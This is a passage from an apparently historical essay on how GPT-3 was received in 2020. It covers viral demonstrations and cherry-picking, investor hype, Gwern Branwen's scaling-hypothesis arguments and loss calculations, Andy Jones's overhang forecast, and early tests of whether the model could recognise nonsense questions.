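Woolf called it a common misconception that the people behind the demonstrations had trained GPT-3 on new data. Business Insider, for example, wrote that Shameem had trained it on code from websites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. That description probably came from confusion with OpenAI's pre-training, because ordinary users could not fine-tune the model in July.

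Jordan Singer, a designer, saw Shameem's posts and decided to try something similar with Figma, a design program, according to the newsletter *I build my ideas* (2020). On 18 July Singer showed a plug-in that turned a description of an app into a screen layout. GPT-3 did only part of the work, though a viewer could easily have credited it with all of it. Given a few examples, it wrote a simple text description of the screen. Singer's own code converted that into a Figma design, arranged the elements, and fetched photographs and icons from existing collections.

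Spreadsheets were another early use. In one of OpenAI's launch examples, GPT-3 filled in a table and suggested categories for it. By August, a list of applications compiled by the engineer Aditya Joshi included an all-purpose Excel function. Synced reported on the list but gave no error rate for the function. Errors matter more in spreadsheets than in fiction because users can't spot a wrong number just by looking at the cell.

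### Fiction, poetry and songs

Branwen spent part of June getting GPT-3 to write poems, puns, dialogues and literary parodies, and published a very long collection of them. One experiment recreated the poems of the electronic bard in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad*, a machine that writes poems on request. Branwen wrote the prompts, adjusted them until they worked, and selected the results. With a good prompt, Branwen had to read about five GPT-3 poems, and sometimes only three, to find one worth showing, compared with 50 to 100 for GPT-2.

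Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, reached a wider audience in July with *GPT-3: An AI that's eerily good at writing almost anything*. It included a Harry Potter screenplay in the style of Raymond Chandler, a Harry Potter rap in the style of Lil Wayne and a user manual for the time machine in *Back to the Future*. Sabeti wrote that he felt he had "seen the future" and that human-level AI might not be far off. He had picked the best of a few tries for about two thirds of the examples.

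Sabeti then published a set of GPT-3's stories without picking the best ones, which few other enthusiasts did. For *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), on the same blog, he invented a story title and author and put one of four introductions above them. The introductions presented an award-winning short story, a short story, a story by somebody writing "plz enjoy", and a story from a fan fiction website. He printed the first five stories for each. In one story from the award-winning set, a crowd greets a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one from the fan fiction set, children find strange black things in the ground, and scientists tell the children's parents that the things are cockroaches.

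Sabeti left out 4 of the 24 outputs, which were things like summaries and copyright notices rather than stories. The other 20 are readable openings, so this set is better evidence of GPT-3's ordinary quality than his first essay. His claim that better introductions led to better stories is weaker, because he ranked the introductions in advance and then judged the stories himself, knowing which introduction each story came from. Sabeti also correctly pointed out that a failure shows only that one prompt did not work. But this makes an enthusiast's claims hard to refute, since there is always another prompt to try.

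### The blog and the newspaper column

Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, wanted to see whether GPT-3 could pass as a blogger. He had no access, so he asked a doctoral student to run the prompts. Porr wrote a headline and an introduction for each post, chose the best of several outputs and published it under the name Adolos with very little editing. In July the first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News. The blog got 26,000 views and 60 subscribers in a week.

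Many news reports treated this as proof that GPT-3 had fooled thousands of readers, but TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) found much weaker evidence in the forum thread. The post had 198 points and 71 comments in 22 discussions, only one of which began by agreeing with the article's points. Most commenters shared their own experiences of being unproductive, and some argued about the headline, which Porr had written. The views show that people clicked on that headline, and only about one view in 430 led to a subscription. One commenter suspected that GPT-3 had written the article, but other users voted the comment down.

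TechTalks thought the successful post was coherent but repetitive, and the others noticeably worse. It also suspected that Porr had edited more than he admitted, because one post contained the words "Since I've started this blog". GPT-3 had no information about the blog's history, but bloggers often write such sentences, so the model could easily have produced one by itself. Porr acknowledged the model's weaknesses in his final post. He had chosen to write about self-help because GPT-3 was better at emotional language than at logic.

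The Guardian hired Porr to help produce an opinion piece that it published on 8 September. According to Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*, the prompt asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI and supplied an introduction that included the line "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." Porr generated eight essays, and the editor Amana Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. Readers shared the result more than 46,000 times.

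The Guardian article shows less about what GPT-3 could write on its own than any of the other demonstrations. The newspaper described its process in a note at the end, but The Next Web (2020) objected that the newspaper had not published the full original essays or a record of the edits. The Guardian had said that the piece took less time to edit than many columns by humans, which The Next Web said could be due to the detailed introduction given to GPT-3. Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, also wanted to see the raw essays, though he thought the article was reasonable journalism.

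Fontanella-Khan replied that editors do the same with human writers, and that the piece was representative of GPT-3's best output. But a human columnist normally submits one draft and is responsible for its argument. An article assembled from the best passages of eight essays may be better than any one of them.

### Why the demonstrations persuaded people

The demonstrations reached people whom the paper had not. Avoid Boring People's *Doctor GPT-3* noted that Google searches for GPT-3 showed only a small bump before the viral tweet and rose sharply after it. The demonstrations were easier to judge than benchmark scores, which mean little to someone who does not know the test or how well other systems do on it. Anyone could see whether a button looked like a watermelon, and a programmer knew roughly how long it would take to make.

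The examples also involved tasks that the paper had barely covered. John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, said that the "almost accidental" discovery that GPT-3 could sort of write code gave him "a slight shiver". OpenAI's launch examples on 11 June had already included code completion, so the discovery was less accidental than it looked. But few people paid attention until Shameem showed GPT-3 generating a web page from a typed sentence.

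People who had worked with earlier models noticed how little preparation GPT-3 needed. One of them, who wrote Dynamically Typed, ran a website of invented podcast episodes. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 for about half an hour on a rented processor to imitate a show. With GPT-3, he pasted in about 30 real episode titles and summaries, typed "Title:" and got new ones. The critic nostalgebraist had not foreseen this kind of use.

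A single example can be good evidence that something is possible. If GPT-3 wrote a working app from a description even once, without copying it, then a language model could do something that some viewers had thought it could not. But one example does not show how often the model succeeds, which benchmarks at least measure. The demonstrations misled people most about this success rate.

### What selection hid

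Woolf estimated how much selection mattered by having GPT-3 imitate his own tweets. He found 30 to 40% of the results funny enough to use, compared with 5 to 10% from GPT-2. The programmer Simon Willison (2020) quoted these figures on 18 July, together with Woolf's conclusion that a failure rate of 60 to 70% was "patently unsuitable for a production application". Branwen's estimates for poetry show a similar pattern:

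| Judge | Type of text | Usable outputs, GPT-2 | Usable outputs, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woolf | Humorous tweets | 5 to 10% | 30 to 40% |
| Branwen | Poems | 1 to 2% | 20 to 33% |

These are rough personal judgements, and both judges knew which model had written what. Still, they agreed that GPT-3 was much better than GPT-2 but failed more often than it succeeded.

Someone who posts only the best of several attempts can make that failure rate disappear. If each output is usable with probability p, and the outputs are independent, the chance of getting at least one usable output in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Taking the middle of each of Woolf's ranges gives:

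| Attempts | GPT-2, p = 7.5% | GPT-3, p = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 35% |
| 3 | 21% | 73% |
| 5 | 32% | 88% |
| 8 | 46% | 97% |

A person choosing from five outputs would nearly always have something good to post, but a product that had to show customers its first output would fail about two times in three. The same model could therefore look excellent on Twitter and be useless in an app, even if nobody lied about it. Selection cannot account for all the excitement, though, because the table shows that a GPT-2 user who made the same five attempts would usually have had nothing good to post.

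Some demonstrators selected both individual sentences and whole texts from GPT-3's output. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, had GPT-3 write replies to philosophers' essays about it. Millière did not have access to the API, so he used AI Dungeon, a game that ran on GPT-3. According to Synced, Millière said that some sentences were not the model's first attempt, and that the two published replies were the most interesting of those it had completed. Millière still thought the results remarkable, but said that a serious assessment would need the API, many trials per task and no selection.

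Woolf had practical objections too. The model was slow, and if a React component took several seconds to generate and three tries to get right, a programmer might do better to write it by hand. OpenAI had not yet announced its prices, and he expected such a large model to be expensive, perhaps too expensive for most start-ups built on it. He also warned that because everyone had the same GPT-3, a company whose only advantage was a clever prompt could lose that advantage as soon as a competitor worked the prompt out. Woolf still considered GPT-3 a real step forward in text generation.

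### Investors and the typology of hype

Woolf traced the change in mood to Shameem's React video, which caught the attention of venture capitalists. On the same day, 17 July, a user called delian posted that GPT-3 had continued his memo on the company Sword Health for several fairly coherent paragraphs, including a section on risk and long-term strategy. Business of Business' *OpenAI’s latest language model GPT-3 is lighting the internet on fire* reproduced the post, in which he concluded, with much swearing, that people like him were finished. Albert Wenger's firm, Union Square Ventures, published a calmer reaction, *Some Thoughts on GPT-3* (2020), whose writer had tried the model and found it impressive. The writer answered the objection that GPT-3 did not understand its sentences by saying that "understanding" was as poorly defined as "intelligence".

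The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the financial reasoning in a podcast on 29 July. Chen and Chokshi (2020), in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, imagined a start-up that raises 10 million dollars and spends half on collecting data, hiring machine learning specialists and renting processors. Frank Chen hoped that a future version of GPT-3 would cut that 5 million to 100,000 dollars, because the start-up would only have to write a few examples. He said repeatedly that it was too early to know whether this would work, and Sonal Chokshi said the examples in circulation were cherry-picked. Chen's favourite example was GPT-3's two-digit arithmetic. That result had been in the GPT-3 paper since May, so some people may also have returned to evidence they had overlooked because of the demonstrations.

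Delip Rao, a machine learning researcher, tried to sort out who was worth listening to. Page Street Labs' *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, Rao's July newsletter, places people on a grid according to how well they know a technology and whether they talk it up or down:

| | Talking it up | Talking it down |
|---|---|---|
| More direct knowledge | Its creators, inventors who see uses for it, a few people with unusual foresight | Experts let down by earlier promises, researchers attached to their own methods, people for whom it is too slow or expensive |
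| Less direct knowledge | Investors, first-time users, futurists, people showing off their access | Cynics, contrarians, loyal followers who repeat them |

Rao thought investors often relied on what their peers believed, on resemblances to earlier successes and on fear of missing out. Investors also had many followers, so their enthusiasm looked more widespread than it was. Most of the early videos Rao saw came from alumni of Y Combinator, the start-up programme Altman used to run, and each served as a pitch deck, the slides founders use to ask investors for money. Rao had no data on this and did not know whether OpenAI had planned it.

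Rao advised readers to treat the videos as an upper limit on what the technology could do at the time, but thought it would be a mistake to ignore GPT-3 because of them. Rao thought the model was best used with a person checking its output. One reason Rao didn't dismiss it was the experience of having taken one or two years to see that a deep learning system's wide win in the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest was more than another small advance.

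The advice about an upper limit holds for reliability, but less well for ability, because users kept finding prompts that got better results from the same model. The grid is also weak because it sorts speakers rather than their claims, so an enthusiast can dismiss any expert critic as attached to old methods. Rao had not yet applied for access to GPT-3 and would be hard to place on the grid's own scale of direct knowledge.

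### Altman's warning and Pesenti's complaint

On 19 July Altman tried to lower expectations. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he tweeted. He called the model impressive but said it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He still expected AI to change the world, but described GPT-3 as only an early glimpse of that change.

Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, had complained the day before about offensive tweets generated by GPT-3. He had entered "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust" into an app that used the model to write tweets from a single word, and the results included antisemitic and otherwise offensive tweets. Pesenti called GPT-3 surprising and creative but unsafe, and wanted more progress on harmful bias before anyone put such models into products. His complaint had some merit because he had used ordinary words in a public app, although he had clearly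 chosen words likely to produce offensive results.

Altman replied that OpenAI shared the concern, and that this was a large part of why it had begun with a limited trial and would review apps before they went live. He also made the pointed remark to Facebook that OpenAI did not yet have a service in production for billions of users. The reply was only partly reassuring, because no such safeguard had stopped the app before Pesenti used it. At the time, OpenAI's web page for trying prompts had a detector for offensive text and a warning that users were dealing with the raw model, but the API itself did not yet have the detector.

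Other users soon ran into the same problem. Woolf had to spend a lot of time removing racist and sexist material from imitations of a comic Twitter account. In August the researcher Abubakar Abid reported how hard it was to get GPT-3 to write about Muslims without mentioning violence. Shane, who posted invented whale facts that summer, wrote on 7 August that she filtered out the problematic results as best she could before posting anything, so readers of posts like hers saw less offensive output than the API produced.

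## Essays that read GPT-3 as evidence for scaling

Gwern Branwen spent part of June 2020 getting GPT-3 to write poems and parodies, but thought the graphs in OpenAI's paper mattered more. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that the graphs supported an old and unpopular theory that intelligence comes from training simple neural networks with simple learning methods on varied experience at a very large scale. In July, Andy Jones's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* estimated how much further the big technology companies could afford to scale up. Both writers expected larger models to be much more capable, but Jones thought companies would rush to build them, while Branwen thought most would not bother.

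### The dates of Branwen's essay

Branwen first published the argument in a monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and later moved it to a page of its own. A bibliography dates *The Scaling Hypothesis* to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper appeared, but Branwen kept revising it for years. Clues in the text date some of the passages:

| Passage | Date |
|---|---|
| The announcement has "sunk almost without a trace" | About the end of May 2020 |
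| Few organisations will change course | After 11 June 2020, since it mentions public access to GPT-3 |
| Google and DeepMind do not believe in scaling | Summer 2020 |
| No new dense model has passed 17 billion parameters | 26 October 2020 |
| Almost nobody will say what larger models will be able to do | December 2020 |
| Why large networks generalise | At least partly 2021 or later, since it cites a 2021 paper |
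| GPT-3 did, roughly, start an arms race | 19 October 2025 |

Neither the argument about text prediction nor the loss calculation has a date. GPT-4 is hypothetical in the calculation, so Branwen wrote it before OpenAI released that model in March 2023.

### The blessings of scale

Branwen wrote that neural networks learn faster, better and more stably when they are bigger and are trained on more data and harder problems. Branwen called this pattern the "blessings of scale" and contrasted it with most research, where small problems are hard and large ones are impossible.

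One example is CoinRun, a research video game that generates its own levels. A program trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels but got worse at others. After training on thousands, it began to handle levels it had never seen. In other examples, training became more stable with scale. BigGAN, an image generator, trained more reliably on a very large collection of images, and OpenAI's *Dota 2* program became stable when each update to its parameters drew on millions of examples.

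Branwen's explanation was that "neural nets are lazy". A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to store the rule for addition. On a small dataset memorising is easier, so the network never learns the rule. Text from the whole internet contains too many sums to memorise, and at some point the rule becomes the easier way to predict them. Branwen thought few-shot learning had emerged in the same way, because the training text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning a general method for picking up tasks is easier than learning each one separately. GPT-2 was perhaps too small, or had too little training, to learn such a method.

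GPT-3's arithmetic fits this account only in part, because its accuracy fell sharply on longer numbers. Branwen blamed some of the failure on the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens, and noted that adding commas to the numbers markedly improved its five-digit addition. The scores are therefore a poor measure of what the model had learned, but the improvement does not show that it had learned the full rule. Branwen also offered the explanation as a suggestion about questions that researchers still debated, and chose the examples, all of which were successes.

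### From predicting text to understanding it

Branwen next considered what a model must know to predict text well. He measured the model's loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Guess at random |
| 5 | Match how often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spell words and use punctuation |
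| Under 3 | Put related words together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Write sentences that sometimes mean something |
| 1 to 2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Predict as well as a person |

The figures are only illustrative. Branwen took them from watching small networks that predict one character at a time.

As a model learns harder patterns, each one reduces its loss by less. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has not learned how names relate to gender would give "he" and "she" equal probability. This adds one bit of loss, but the sentence has 73 characters, so the average rises by only about 0.014 bits per character, even though a reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once. Failing to account for a character's death ten sentences earlier adds even less, under a ten-thousandth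 of a bit per character by Branwen's estimate.

Branwen argued that removing the last small part of the loss would require most of what people mean by intelligence, writing that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction." A model would have to correctly predict every passage that depends on cause and effect, other people's motives or a chain of reasoning.

### Branwen's doubts

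This argument is about a perfect predictor and doesn't show that training would ever produce one. In a section of *The Scaling Hypothesis* on reasons for doubt, Branwen wrote that the argument had never seemed convincing and felt too much like a magic trick. Computer scientists already knew of methods that would solve any problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe.

Branwen listed several ways scaling could have failed. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists. The networks might have needed to be impossibly large, or abstraction might have needed a different design. A model might have used all its capacity on facts and surface patterns, and kept getting slightly better at prediction without ever learning to think.

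GPT-3's results also changed the position of Branwen, one of the best-known enthusiasts for scaling. Branwen had expected OpenAI's next model to have about 100 billion parameters, and had thought from the performance of Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and others that the curves were beginning to bend, so that by then it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss was still falling roughly as forecast. Branwen had also been highly sceptical of scaling's advocates in the 2000s, and now wrote, "I was wrong and they were right." Nostalgebraist had found the same graphs disappointing.

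### The cost of going further

Branwen estimated that training GPT-3 cost about 5 million dollars and thought that models with trillions of parameters might need budgets of 10 to 100 million. IBM reportedly spent 5 million on the final version of Deep Blue, its chess computer, in 1997. The fusion reactor ITER has cost more than 5,000 times as much as GPT-3. Branwen thought a GPT-3 a hundred times larger would cost up to a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Multiplying GPT-3's cost by a hundred gives about 500 million dollars, which is closer to a fiftieth, but a large company could afford either amount.

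Branwen also used the price of computing to explain why neural networks had looked like a dead end for so long. The AI researcher Peter Norvig recalled in an interview that he and his fellow students built one in about 1981. They ran it on a real problem overnight and then for another day, but it did not find a solution, so they went back to programming knowledge by hand. Branwen estimated that a 2020 processor could do the same amount of calculation in under a millisecond.

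### The loss calculation

Branwen then asked what more computation would buy. OpenAI had fitted a curve to its results that gives the loss L from the computation C used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days:

L(C) = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give a loss of 1.73, and each further tenfold increase multiplies the loss by about 0.895.

| Computation, relative to GPT-3 | Loss | Perplexity | Fall in loss from GPT-3 |
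|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 5.7 | |
| 10 | 1.55 | 4.7 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 3.5 | 28% |

The last row needs 3.64 million petaflop/s-days of compute, so it depends on the curve holding far beyond the evidence. Kaplan and colleagues had expected their laws to break down long before that amount of compute.

Branwen rounded the final fall in loss to 30% and compared it with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which had supposedly halved the loss from 3.3 to 1.73. He asked what a further 30% fall would bring if halving the loss had brought so many new abilities.

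The apparent halving of the loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3 comes from mixing up units. GPT-2's perplexity on its own kind of web text was about 10. Branwen took the logarithm to base 2, which gives 3.32 bits. OpenAI's curve almost certainly uses natural logarithms, which give a loss of 2.30. The January 2020 law from Kaplan and colleagues also gives 2.30 for a model with GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. In matching units, the loss fell by a quarter, from 2.30 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3. On OpenAI's curve, halving GPT-2's loss would take about 5,000 times as much computation as GPT-3 used.

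Even the figure of a quarter is approximate, because the two numbers come from different test texts. A footnote in the essay gives perplexities for two tests that both models took without examples, and converting these to losses gives very different answers:

| Test | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-3 perplexity | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Tree Bank, a standard set of English sentences | 35.7 | 20.5 | 16% |
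| LAMBADA | 8.6 | 3.0 | 49% |

Correcting the units helps Branwen's case in one way. Scaling had reduced the loss less than Branwen thought, so GPT-3's new abilities came from a smaller improvement in prediction. The next 28% fall in loss would then be proportionally at least as large as the fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

### Why a lower loss does not predict abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one ability can barely affect it. Nobody could tell from OpenAI's curve that a model had learned arithmetic, or predict when one would. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 10% to giving it 90%. The model has learned to add, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. On the curve, 2.7% more computation would have the same effect.

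Readers who tried to forecast abilities had to look at each task separately. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* projected benchmark scores from the results of OpenAI's eight models, and warned that the scaling laws cannot give these scores directly because the tasks differ from predicting the next token. *Predictions for GPT-N* found that scores rose linearly on TriviaQA, exponentially on arithmetic, and in hard-to-interpret steps on ANLI. It concluded that about half of the skills in the GPT-3 paper would probably not improve much with model size.

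Branwen made one forecast by eye, that models would beat many benchmarks, including WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. But Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the size they did, and wrote that nobody knew what a lower loss would add. According to a note from December 2020, almost no researcher had been willing to state which abilities models with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would have.

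The essay is nevertheless harsh on researchers who doubted scaling. Branwen accused them of having no coherent account of how AI progresses and of learning nothing from failed predictions, and challenged them to name a task or a number that would change their minds. It is reasonable to ask this of anyone who is certain that powerful AI is far away. But believers in scaling had not predicted GPT-3's particular abilities either, and a sceptic could fairly reply that a theory that predicts only that something impressive will emerge is hard to prove wrong.

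### An estimate of human-level prediction

In another footnote Branwen estimated how much computation a language model would need to predict text as well as a person does, and called the extrapolation irresponsible. Branwen guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, which puts the human loss at 0.86. The extrapolated curve reaches 0.86 at 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, which would have cost about 10 trillion dollars in 2020.

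If the computation used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, such a model would arrive in about 2027, although Branwen thought this result was a good reason to expect the trend to break. If developers instead waited for the cost to halve every 16 months, the model would cost about a billion dollars by 2038.

The estimate depends on the guess that GPT-3's loss was twice a person's, and the evidence for that was thin. Branwen found no measurements of how well people predict GPT-2's web text. For LAMBADA, OpenAI had once mentioned a human perplexity of 1 to 2 without giving a source. Because the exponent in the formula is so small, a modest change in the guess changes the estimate greatly. If GPT-3's loss was 1.5 times a person's, a model would need only about 4,700 times GPT-3's computation to match a person.

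### Scott Alexander's indecision

Scott Alexander, who wrote the widely read blog Slate Star Codex, compared Branwen's and nostalgebraist's views on GPT-3 on 10 June 2020, the day before the API opened. He called both writers smart and said he broadly trusted them on AI, but noted that they disagreed strongly about what the model implied and said he did not know enough to settle it. A podcast episode, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), followed two days later.

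Branwen and nostalgebraist disagreed even though both had experience with language models and had read the same paper. Branwen had used GPT-2 to write poetry, compose music and play a little chess, and nostalgebraist had built his Tumblr bot with it. Nostalgebraist later named Branwen among those who made what he called the enthusiast's argument, that a falling loss would lead to general intelligence. He disagreed with it mostly about timing, and the GPT-3 paper had no data on that. Alexander was undecided, which was a fair response to the evidence available in June.

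### Jones and the overhang

Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, published the post on LessWrong in late July, when many people were posting GPT-3 demonstrations on Twitter. Jones used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could build transformative AI but have not realised that they can. Once somebody notices, progress can be very sudden, because the money and hardware are already there. Jones feared that the world was in an overhang, and expected GPT-3 to prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects a hundred times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

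Jones first compared GPT-3's cost with the budgets of large technology companies. GPT-3 had cost perhaps 5 million dollars in computing and another 10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about 20 billion dollars a year on research and development and another 20 billion on buildings and equipment. A model a hundred times larger, at a billion dollars, would take around 1% of the three companies' combined annual spending in these areas. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was already raising 2 billion dollars at a time for a technology that Jones thought was much further from market.

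Jones then estimated the price of a petaflop/s-day. Nvidia's V100 processor cost 10,000 dollars and performed about 30 trillion operations per second, so it took 33 of them to reach a petaflop per second. Spread over a year, that comes to roughly 1,000 dollars a day. A cheap gaming card, at 1,000 dollars and 125 trillion operations of the kind neural networks use most, brought the price down to 25 dollars. Multiplying these prices by GPT-3's computation gives a range for larger models:

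| Model | At $1,000 per petaflop/s-day | At $25 per petaflop/s-day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

The right-hand column is a theoretical minimum. Jones suspected that other bottlenecks kept anyone from reaching it, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. Jones's own estimate for a model a thousand times larger was a billion dollars.

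Jones also looked for obstacles other than money. A model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. Running the model might cost 2 dollars a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer. Hardware was a tighter limit. GPT-3 had used about 1% of the data centre chips that Nvidia sold in a quarter, so several companies each building a model a hundred times larger would use up the supply. Connecting 500,000 processors instead of 500 might also take new methods and more than a few months. The most serious limit, because money could not remove it, was that the scaling law might break down at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used.

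The prediction failed. Nine months later Jones called the post "shrill", regretted not having made more concrete forecasts, and thought a hundredfold increase within the next year and a half very unlikely. Jones still believed that companies could afford far larger models, but had found it much harder than expected to persuade the people who controlled the budgets. Jones had also assumed that other people had changed their minds about as much, but knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even among people who might have been expected to.

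### Branwen's forecast and its outcome

Branwen had expected this reluctance. After the API opened, Branwen acknowledged in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 had finally drawn some public notice, but thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Branwen thought other laboratories had the money and the hardware and lacked only "the courage of their convictions".

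Branwen, an outsider, inferred each laboratory's reasons from papers, interviews and researchers' posts on Twitter. In Branwen's view, Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories, was too practical to spend heavily on an idea as speculative as scaling. DeepMind, the other, held what Branwen called the weak scaling hypothesis. It expected to reproduce the brain's abilities one at a time by inventing the right algorithm for each and then enlarging it, which might take another decade or two. Branwen thought OpenAI, which was smaller and poorer, could not beat DeepMind at that approach and so had little to lose by betting on size.

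The forecast held for the first few months. On 26 October 2020, Branwen noted that no new dense model had passed even Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters. In 2021, Branwen still stood by a narrower version of the forecast. Other organisations had imitated GPT-3 and caught up, but none had built a model a hundred times larger.

By May 2022 the original version's forecast was wrong about the leading laboratories. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that several organisations had made their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one publicly, and DeepMind and Google Brain were now prioritising scaling. The forecast may have been more accurate about individual researchers. Branwen still called scaling a minority paradigm and thought the overwhelming majority of deep learning researchers had no interest in it, with many extremely hostile, but gave no figures. Branwen also complained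 that people who had once scoffed at scaling now called its success boringly obvious. If that is accurate, some researchers had changed their minds without saying so, which would make the change hard to trace in their publications.

The 2022 review made new predictions, and Branwen later added notes on how they had turned out, some of them in 2025:

| Prediction in May 2022 | Branwen's later note |
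|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | The most important wrong prediction |
| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples, inputs altered to deceive them | Not yet proven, and researchers had abandoned the subject |
| Models will keep learning from new data as a natural result of scale | Research strongly supports it, but nobody uses it in practice |
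| A larger version of Gato, DeepMind's model for many kinds of task, may or may not generalise remarkably | Unknown, because DeepMind dropped the project to build a rival to ChatGPT |
| Neural networks will start to take over the analysis of data in tables | Largely true |

Branwen graded these predictions personally, so the favourable verdicts deserve some caution, and the error Branwen admitted is more informative. In 2020 Branwen had asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into a space race. Branwen later wrote that this moment came with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Branwen described ChatGPT as a somewhat improved version, with a more convenient web page, of InstructGPT, a model OpenAI had made from GPT-3. Branwen also wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had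 foreseen how popular ChatGPT would be.

Another note, from October 2025, answers "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. The two notes credit different models, but they are compatible if GPT-3 led laboratories to build large language models and ChatGPT led their parent companies to release them to the public.

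## Sceptical tests and arguments about understanding, July to November 2020

Gwern Branwen had argued that a program would need true understanding to predict text perfectly. GPT-3 was far from a perfect predictor, and in the second half of 2020 several people tested how much it understood. Some asked it questions a child could answer, and others asked questions that made no sense. Most of these tests were small, and other users often got better answers by changing the prompt, so people argued over what a wrong answer proved.

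### How many eyes the sun has

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer with early access to the API, wanted to know how close GPT-3 was to passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a written conversation whether the other party is a machine. For the July 2020 blog post *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker used OpenAI's suggested default prompt for questions and answers, which contained five ordinary factual questions with their correct answers.

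GPT-3 answered most ordinary questions well. It placed Toledo in the northwest corner of Ohio and correctly named the player Capablanca beat to become world chess champion. It got four of five weight comparisons right, but answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker guessed that it would do worst on things nobody writes about, and began asking it questions with no sensible answer.

| Question | GPT-3's answer |
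|---|---|
| How many eyes does a giraffe have? | Two |
| How many eyes does my foot have? | Two |
| How many eyes does the sun have? | One |
| How many bonks are in a quoit? | Three |
| Who was president of the United States in 1600? | Queen Elizabeth I |
| What number comes before 10,000? | Nine thousand and ninety-nine |

Lacker thought the answer about 1600 was a good guess in its way, since it named a prominent ruler of the period. The last question in the table does have an answer, but working it out takes several steps, and GPT-3 failed on other tasks of this kind too. It wrote a correct line of code for reversing a list, but couldn't reverse a list of eight numbers itself.

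The prompt partly explains the nonsense answers. All five of its examples paired a reasonable question with a confident answer, so GPT-3 was unlikely to respond by objecting to the question. Lacker pointed this out and linked to a prompt by Nick Cammarata of OpenAI. Cammarata's prompt described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and included two examples of nonsense. With this prompt, GPT-3 rejected the question about bonks.

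Arram Sabeti, whose GPT-3 stories had been popular that July, tested a longer version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. By his count, GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it got wrong were about information it could not have had, such as the password to Larry Page's email account.

The other mistakes suggest that GPT-3 was partly matching surface features. It first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and Sabeti noticed that both of the prompt's examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. After he added two sensible ones, GPT-3 answered correctly. He also turned some of his nonsense examples into eight sensible questions with similar words. GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?", because the prompt had used Hawaii and rainbows in a nonsense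 question. Sabeti reported these failures but did not include them in his totals.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, later suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones. Davis (2022) tested a newer version with a prompt that also allowed "I don't know". GPT-3 treated it as nonsense to ask whether there are as many muses as planets, and answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. It gave direct answers to only seven questions, and five were correct. Davis concluded that it distinguished the three kinds of question better than chance, but not reliably.

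Cammarata's prompt therefore showed that GPT-3 could sometimes recognise nonsense, contrary to the strongest reading of Lacker's result, but not that it could do so reliably.

### Grape juice and a bathing suit

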